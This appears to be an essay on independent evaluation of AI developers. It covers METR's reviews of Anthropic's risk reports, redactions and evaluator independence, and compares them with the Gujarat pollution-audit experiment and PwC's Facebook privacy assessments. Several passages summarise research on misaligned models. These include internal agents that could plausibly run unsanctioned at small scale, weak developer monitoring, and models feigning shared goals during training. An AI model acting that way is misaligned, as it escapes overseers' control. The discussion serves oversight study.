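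### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research. The worry is that a model able to do scientific work without people could speed up weapons or AI development too much for anyone to respond in time. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

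Anthropic's evidence included a survey of 16 employees about their use of the model. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, Anthropic shared the survey questions, an internal review and material on how it monitors the acceleration of its research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also knew from its earlier research how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

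Sixteen answers can establish little about what the whole staff thinks. If 17% of the staff thought the model could replace a researcher, the chance that 16 people picked at random would all say it could not is 0.83 to the power of 16, or about 5%. Even a unanimous survey would therefore have been just about compatible with one employee in six disagreeing.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The mistake is small, but each answer in a survey of 16 accounts for more than six percentage points. METR could find the error only because it had seen more than the published summary.

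METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, when AI could speed up research a great deal before reaching that point. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely only on the evidence in the report. But it agreed that the risk was very low because, by May, it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

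The result is awkward for Anthropic because some of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. Anthropic may have had better reasons in February than it wrote down, since its researchers worked with the model every day. METR did not examine whether the release should have waited for stronger evidence.

METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and earlier warning signs of faster progress. It also wrote an updated review based on changes Anthropic planned to make, but advised readers to use the original, which covers the report as METR first received it.

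### The October 2026 review of misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers the dangers of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

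The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's risk assessment was right. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

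METR's reason for agreeing matters to anyone who relies on its review. Good monitoring by the developer may keep the next model safe too, but a model's inability to do serious damage becomes a weaker reason for confidence as Anthropic improves its models. An insurer writing a one-year policy in October could learn from METR's review that the risk had probably been low in July, but not much about the risk the following summer.

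The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a weakness can help someone exploit it.

In auditing terms, a best guess falls well short of reasonable assurance, and probably short of limited assurance too. Jurkovic and colleagues heavily qualified their conclusion, so the headline "METR agrees risk was low" would be accurate but would omit most of what they found.

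Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes, none of which affected its conclusions.

A review without redactions can still depend on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had withheld the examples from its own report, and METR's review could refer to them in general terms, so Anthropic didn't need to redact them from the review.

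There is no sign that Anthropic has ever vetoed a METR review, but a vetoed review might leave no public trace. While a company can veto reviews, the published ones are a less reliable guide to what reviewers think of it in general.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work on automated research produced a clearer example of the gap between private and public reports. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

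METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate of 1.97, which is below 2. But a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when Anthropic privately considered one plausible. This matters because one threshold in Anthropic's policy applies when AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Faster research does not necessarily double overall progress, so the private sentence doesn't prove that Anthropic had reached the threshold, though it makes the question look much closer than the public sentence did.

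In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing that threshold can make an outside review mandatory, but METR was already reviewing this report, so whether the models had crossed it made little practical difference. It could matter more for a report that Anthropic has not asked anyone to review.

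### Measuring the acceleration

On the same day, METR published the results of a larger project, in which it measured the acceleration itself instead of reviewing Anthropic's argument about it. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

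Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. A task is well-specified if it is clear and somebody can grade the result, so the estimate doesn't cover progress on messier work.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

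acceleration = growth per year after October 2025 / growth per year before it ≈ 1.9

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and, as Brinsa explains, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

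Because the measure is a ratio, it also depends on the earlier period. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, giving a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio below 1.5. METR itself raised the possibility that the earlier period was slow. It also got a lower ratio, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

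METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, a company that had doubled its pace would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about the 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

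METR also used informal staff polls here, but gave them little weight. Employees who answered in October said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure can't be compared with METR's estimate, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run, and the idea may turn out to be useless.

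METR worked entirely from records and interviews. It could see scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try the models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) counts both this and METR's lack of unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems among the important limitations. Anthropic produced many of the scores, and METR could check their consistency but had fewer ways to check their accuracy.

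METR obtained the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. Nobody could have learned these dates from product launches. Allowing wide internal use is itself a safety decision, and the dates help show when the company made it.

### What Anthropic removed

The public can read METR's conclusions about acceleration, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was entitled to disclose whether it had done so and whether METR's findings relied heavily on the redacted material.

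METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The missing details on bottlenecks may matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further, and infers that AI might be fully improving itself (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) within a year. That inference depends heavily on a finding whose supporting details Anthropic removed.

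Another expert might also have interpreted the evidence differently. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Its own team was not unanimous. Readers therefore lose more by relying on METR's reading than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on X but accepted that they made the work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

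Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how a leading developer doubled its pace would help every competitor, including careless ones. In September, during METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and publishing such an account would have worked against that. But the same reason could justify removing nearly anything informative about progress, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this problem and still protect its secrets by letting a second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, read what METR read and publish an opinion on it.

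The timing gave the findings a wider audience. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors could read that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which many of them would presumably welcome, but they could not check the figure.

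### Six METR staff with employee-like access

In October, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems to nearly the same extent as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

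Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning. The aim is to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily routine, since both groups work among the staff and can follow up on a question the same afternoon, but not their powers. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their questions, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

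The November assessment does not show how well the new terms work, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Jurkovic and colleagues also wrote that they had been engaged before the announcement and did not have the access it describes. The first real test of the new terms will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic thinks would help a competitor. If Anthropic again removed most of the important evidence, it would be hard to call the redactions narrow.

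### OpenAI's terms and the four-company exercise

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), in which it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

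Using four assessors instead of relying mainly on one may usefully reveal disagreements among them. But if each has a narrow scope, they could miss a problem that spans two of those scopes, and nobody outside the company would have the full picture. Delays also matter more in this industry than in most, because a warning about a model loses much of its value if it comes out after the company has released the next one.

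The terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI had to approve METR's post before it could be published. METR had worked under a similar arrangement for GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had left out some long extracts of the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details of an "assurance checklist", a set of statements OpenAI had made to METR about the model. Sato said that these omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that prior review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

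That may be right, but the checklist was useful for outsiders to see. Its statements were management representations, which METR could not fully test, and readers need the exact wording to tell how carefully OpenAI had phrased them.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether such agents could start running on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have kept this going against a determined effort to stop them. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though each could redact non-public information about itself.

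Each company could also leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. All four stayed, but if this option becomes a standard term, readers will not know whether a future report covers all the companies that started or only those content with how the process was going.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could use | The company's control over publication |
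|---|---|---|
| Four-company exercise, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information on abilities, monitoring and progress | No approval of the public report; could redact its own information or leave silently |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, before release | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part; Anthropic redacted nothing |
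| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; may request delays |

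The companies have gradually but unevenly given up some control over what METR publishes. In the four-company exercise, METR could publish without anyone's approval. Months later, one METR post still needed OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic could still veto one of METR's reviews.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics doubt that METR is large enough to do these reviews, independent enough of the people it assesses, or free to report what it finds.

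The size of METR's review is the easiest thing to check. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for 11 weeks, which is about 28 weeks of work, or a little over half a year for one person. They studied a single question about one company, and their answer was a range from 1.1 to 2.9. Six people with permanent access can do more, but they have to keep up with a developer whose pace, by METR's estimate, has doubled.

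METR can afford to grow. In August 2026, it reported in *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. But this money will not quickly increase the number of people who can do this work, because most of them either work for the developers or know people who do.

Critics also complain that evaluators are socially close to the companies, since they and the companies' AI safety researchers often come from the same small field. Some object to the influence of effective altruism in that field. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

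Disclosure and a second reader are sensible precautions, similar to those financial auditors use, but they don't remove the incentive to please Anthropic. An evaluator who hopes to work there one day has a reason to be agreeable long before any job talks begin, and no disclosure rule would reveal that hope.

The strongest objection is probably that METR depends on the companies for access. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the four-company exercise wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR itself provides much of the evidence. It wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected how it designed the exercise, including the option to leave silently, and had made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.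 It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which an insurer or a large customer would want.

In the November assessment, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Few auditors write this so plainly in the report itself. The disclosure helps readers discount METR's findings, though they still have to guess by how much.

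METR's main defence of its independence is that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free tokens. For the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Refusing payment removes the usual worry that an auditor may go easy on a client to be hired again, but METR still needs developers to invite it back.

METR's record is also some evidence of its independence. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in May, called the August argument far from adequate in October, and found in November that the company might have crossed a threshold. An organisation mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would have written something milder. If the relationship distorts METR's work, the distortion is more likely to be in what METR leaves out than in what it publishes, and readers have no good way to check for omissions.

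In explaining why it chose METR, Anthropic says it wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals during training. It also requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. These requirements are somewhat hard to meet together, because people with the necessary expertise have often worked closely with the developers.

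A company also takes a security risk when it gives outsiders access to confidential information. METR reported two security incidents of its own earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. Anthropic can still reasonably cite such incidents as a reason to limit how many outsiders see its training methods, which makes it harder to arrange a larger and more varied group of evaluators.

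### How far METR examined decisions

METR has also said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability, although some people assign it that role. Its access has grown a great deal since it said this, but most of its work on Anthropic still addresses how dangerous the models are and whether the company's argument about the danger is convincing. A governance audit would instead examine who decided to go ahead, what they had read and whether anyone objected.

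METR has seen some records that such an audit would use. Anthropic's internal reviews, two of which METR read, show whether staff challenged the company's argument before it was made public. The dates when models became available to employees help establish the order of decisions about internal use. METR could also compare a public sentence with the private estimate behind it, much as an auditor compares a board's minutes with what managers knew.

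In each case METR used the material to judge a claim about risk. It did not publish findings on who approved the sentence "not yet by a factor of 2", whether anyone had proposed different wording, or whether the board had seen the private estimate. It also did not report whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally decide whether a risk report is adequate, had considered METR's criticisms from May before they accepted the August report. Anthropic may have good answers to these questions.

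METR once planned to examine how Anthropic carries out its commitments by checking how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety. But if a company can cancel a check after it has begun, it can influence which of its claims an outsider tests. An auditor would want to know who cancelled this one and why.

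With access like an employee's, METR's embedded team could in principle check whether Anthropic follows its own release procedures. It could read approval messages, ask to see the conditions attached to a release and find out whether staff had met them. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but those assessments do not need to cover release procedures. A customer would learn more about them from the procedural review that Anthropic has promised to commission about once a year, if Anthropic chooses to publish it.

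## Auditor independence in Gujarat's factories and at Facebook

METR accepts no payment from the developers it assesses, but in most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Commercial auditors of AI developers would probably work the same way. Outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained, so it is hard to measure whether this arrangement distorts what auditors report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested this by having other people repeat the auditors' measurements.

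### How factories bought clean reports

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a certified private firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

The High Court of Gujarat, which created the scheme, had included safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

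In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and factories all told them the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Taking all the required measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

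The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 factories due for audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked the factories at random. In 2009 and 2010, 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors, while the other 233 had a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
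- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

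Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts all the pollutants on one scale. The researchers then averaged each auditor's gaps, which reduced the effect of ordinary day-to-day changes in pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

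### What changed, and how certain it is

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particle levels in a narrow band just below the legal limit at 73% of these factories, while the engineers found levels in that band at 19%. The engineers found 59% of the factories over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

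Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 16 to 31 points, so the improvement was clearly large, but some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned it to a factory than when the factory hired it. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

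The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The standard error was 0.10, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true reduction could have been tiny or twice the estimate. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group also raised the estimate. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

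The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. When emissions were more than ten times the limit, the regulator usually warned the factory that it would be closed or ordered the utility to cut off its power. It seldom did either for small violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report.

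The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. Auditors could have taken the higher pay and gone on inventing readings if no one had made repeat visits. Lenient auditors would still have found it easy to get hired without random assignment, even with repeat visits. An AI developer that paid its auditor through a common pool but chose the firm itself could not cite this experiment as proof that its arrangement works.

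### What Facebook asked PwC to assess

There is no public evidence that PwC falsified anything in its privacy assessments of Facebook, but its favourable reports coincided with one of the best-known privacy failures of the past decade.

In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

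The FTC's order required the assessor to list Facebook's privacy controls and explain why they suited a company of its kind and how they met the order's terms. The assessor also had to certify that the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The order did not explicitly require the assessor to look for weaknesses or state what evidence it relied on.

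Facebook defined the programme that PwC tested. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described it as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC's 2017 report concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance". But MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* shows that the opinion ended with the qualification that it was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion." A reader who missed those words could easily mistake the report for an assessment of Facebook's privacy in general.

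### Cambridge Analytica and the 2017 report

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, acquired data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), the data was collected in 2014, and Facebook learned in late 2015 that someone had sold it.

PwC's 2017 report covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. Engadget's dates put the collection in the previous assessment period, but Facebook found out about the sale during the period of the 2017 report. *FOIA Cases*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), dates the collection from 2014 to 2016, which would put some of it in the later period too. Either way, Facebook knew about the sale more than a year before PwC finished its report in April 2017.

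PwC may not have known about the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) noted that the published version of the report did not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC. More than half of its 54 pages were completely blacked out. If Facebook did not tell PwC, an honest assessor could have tested every listed control and missed the incident, but if PwC did know, its opinion is much harder to defend.

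The controls could also have worked as described without covering the main danger. For example, if Facebook reliably checked each app before giving it access to data, an auditor testing that check would find nothing wrong, even if Facebook did little to find out what the developer did with the data afterwards.

In emails published by EPIC (2018), FTC staff also wrote that PwC's 2015 report "does not demonstrate whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions". Facebook had bought WhatsApp during the period the report covered. PwC explained that it had left out businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself. PwC did test Facebook's controls where those businesses used them.

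PwC addressed this explanation to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it to the FTC. Facebook added a control for acquisitions in 2015, and PwC tested it for the next report. But the FTC asked about acquisitions again in June 2017, and received a letter from each company. PwC's letter confirmed that Facebook's description matched PwC's report.

PwC had the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's auditors, which may have influenced its assessment. But an examiner the company doesn't pay can also be satisfied too soon. EPIC (2018) recounts that Ireland's data protection regulator found Facebook's safeguards for third-party apps inadequate in 2011 and its response satisfactory in 2012, about two years before Cambridge Analytica got its data.

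### What the FTC changed in 2019

In July 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, Facebook had misrepresented both users' control over their data and what it made available to third parties, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had repeatedly certified that programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

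The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also rewrote the terms of the assessments.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook selects; the FTC approves | Facebook selects; an independent board committee and the FTC approve |
| Task | Certify that the controls work well enough | Judge how well each part of the programme works, and identify gaps |
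| Evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | Also state the evidence and why it is sufficient; do not rely "primarily" on management's assertions |
| Facebook's duties to the assessor | None specified | Disclose all material facts and hand over all relevant material that is not legally privileged |
| Privacy incidents | No special reports | Report misuse of 500 or more users' data by outside parties to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming it |
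| Dismissal by Facebook | No special rule | Only if most of the committee agrees |
| Businesses covered | Facebook | Facebook and WhatsApp |

The FTC announced its power to approve or remove the assessor as one of the improvements. But the 2012 order had already let an FTC official reject any assessor, and PwC's reports still caused problems. A regulator can approve a competent and respectable firm without improving the instructions the firm receives.

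The 2019 order's limit on management's assertions matters more. The assessor has to sign a statement that it did not rely primarily on them. It can still accept a manager's statement if it relies mostly on other evidence, but it must name that evidence, so the FTC can check whether the evidence supports the assessor's findings.

The duty to report incidents addresses the Cambridge Analytica problem most directly. If it had applied in 2015, Facebook would have had to tell its assessor about the misuse soon after confirming it. The assessor must also meet the board committee every quarter, partly without managers present, so it can raise matters that managers would prefer to leave out.

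The first report under the new order was much more critical. The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found that "substantial additional work is required", according to the regulatory news service MLex. In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) emphasised the praise, calling the order "a watershed moment", but acknowledged the "gaps and weaknesses" that Protiviti had identified.

The new instructions may not fully explain the difference between the reports. Protiviti was a different firm, and it examined a rebuilt programme in its first six months, when any assessor would expect to find problems. Still, Protiviti criticised Facebook even though Facebook had again selected its own assessor.

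The public learned little about the criticisms. The FTC could read what Protiviti had found, but the public saw only a redacted version of the report, which ran to more than 230 pages. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes how the redactions made it hard for outsiders to judge whether Facebook was complying.

### Which of these problems AI developers share

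Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please their clients and gave false answers to a clear question. PwC may have answered honestly, but the question it answered was narrow and its evidence was possibly weak. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other. A randomly assigned assessor could still have known nothing about Cambridge Analytica, and asking Gujarat's auditors to explain their evidence might only have led them to invent more of it.

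AI auditors could be more tempted to please their clients. In its first year, the Gujarat study included 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories, so a firm that lost one client could look for another. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and losing one of them could cost an auditor much of its income. But Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when a few audit firms dominate the market. They add that recent US history shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

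Investors and customers can borrow a check from Gujarat and compare the price of an audit with the cost of doing the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit of an AI developer would cost $1 million or more. If a developer says it paid $100,000 for such an audit, the auditor probably relied heavily on what the company told it.

The problem of a narrow audit question applies even more readily to AI developers, because it can arise without anyone being dishonest. If Larkmoor asked an auditor only about compliance on release day, the auditor could correctly approve L3 without mentioning the new threshold.

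A developer such as Larkmoor could put much of the FTC's 2019 order into an ordinary audit contract, promising to disclose all material facts, report incidents promptly, and let the auditor look for gaps beyond the listed controls. The main difference is enforcement. Facebook violates a government order if it misleads its assessor, and may face a large penalty. An auditor misled by Larkmoor could resign or perhaps sue, but either would be costly, and outsiders might never learn the reason.

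### What a second auditor can remeasure

Repeat measurements work in Gujarat because two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit that the factory doesn't control. Some evidence about AI models can also be rechecked. A second auditor can repeat the first one's checks on L3's test scores, weights and filters if Larkmoor has kept the exact build and settings.

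Random checks also deter less when there are few decisions to check. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten reports, and each has a 20% chance of a repeat visit that would expose the fraud. The chance of escaping every check is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a developer makes three major releases a year and the auditor falsifies all three reports, the chance is 0.8^3, or about 51%. Checks would therefore have to cover a much larger share of AI auditors' reports than they did in Gujarat to create a similar risk of exposure.

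The choice between a 20% and a 30% threshold is different, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. A serious accident might show that Larkmoor chose badly, but such accidents are rare, and their absence doesn't show that the choice was sound. Larkmoor can also change its own threshold, whereas no factory in Gujarat could change the limit it had to meet.

This limits how far AI audits can copy the bonus for accuracy. It makes sense to pay auditors a bonus for matching a second team's test results, but a bonus for matching its opinion on whether a release was safe would encourage them to predict what their colleagues will think and keep unusual concerns to themselves. It would be better to pay a fixed fee for these judgments and publish the auditors' disagreements.

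Accurate audit reports may also influence AI developers less than they influenced Gujarat's factories. In the year before the experiment, the state's regulator cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits. Factories knew that a bad report could shut them down. A developer that expects only some critical press coverage has much less reason to change what it does.

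### Other ways to pay for an audit

Brundage and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to urgently explore alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors. Meanwhile, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

The alternatives all have costs.

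| Arrangement | Advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay into a common pool, and an outside body assigns the auditor | A developer cannot reward leniency with more work | The body must set fair fees and resist lobbying; the auditor may lack the right expertise |
| The government pays | The auditor doesn't depend on the developer for income | Public money; political pressure; difficulty hiring specialists |
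| Investors, insurers or customers pay | The auditor works for people who rely on the report | Each may wait for someone else to pay; those who pay may want to keep the results private |
| Donors pay | No fee from the developer | Funding depends on donors' priorities; the developer may still control access |
| The developer pays a fixed fee in advance and cannot easily dismiss the auditor | Cheap and quick to introduce | The developer may still choose a more lenient firm next time |

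Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that supports the worry about who pays auditors. One study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement for rating agencies to be paid up front. Up-front payment makes it harder to withhold fees after an unwelcome rating, but an agency can still worry about losing the next job.

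Rotating auditors regularly does little if every available firm wants a reputation for being easy to work with. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with each factory, but false reports were still common. Regular rotation has prominent supporters, including three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The evidence is strongest for a common pool, although it covers only two years of a simpler kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues note that over a longer period the people making repeat visits might begin to collude with the auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning a client's affairs takes time, as it surely does at an AI developer. A body might keep a list of a few vetted teams, assign each to a developer for three years, and send another team to repeat part of the work.

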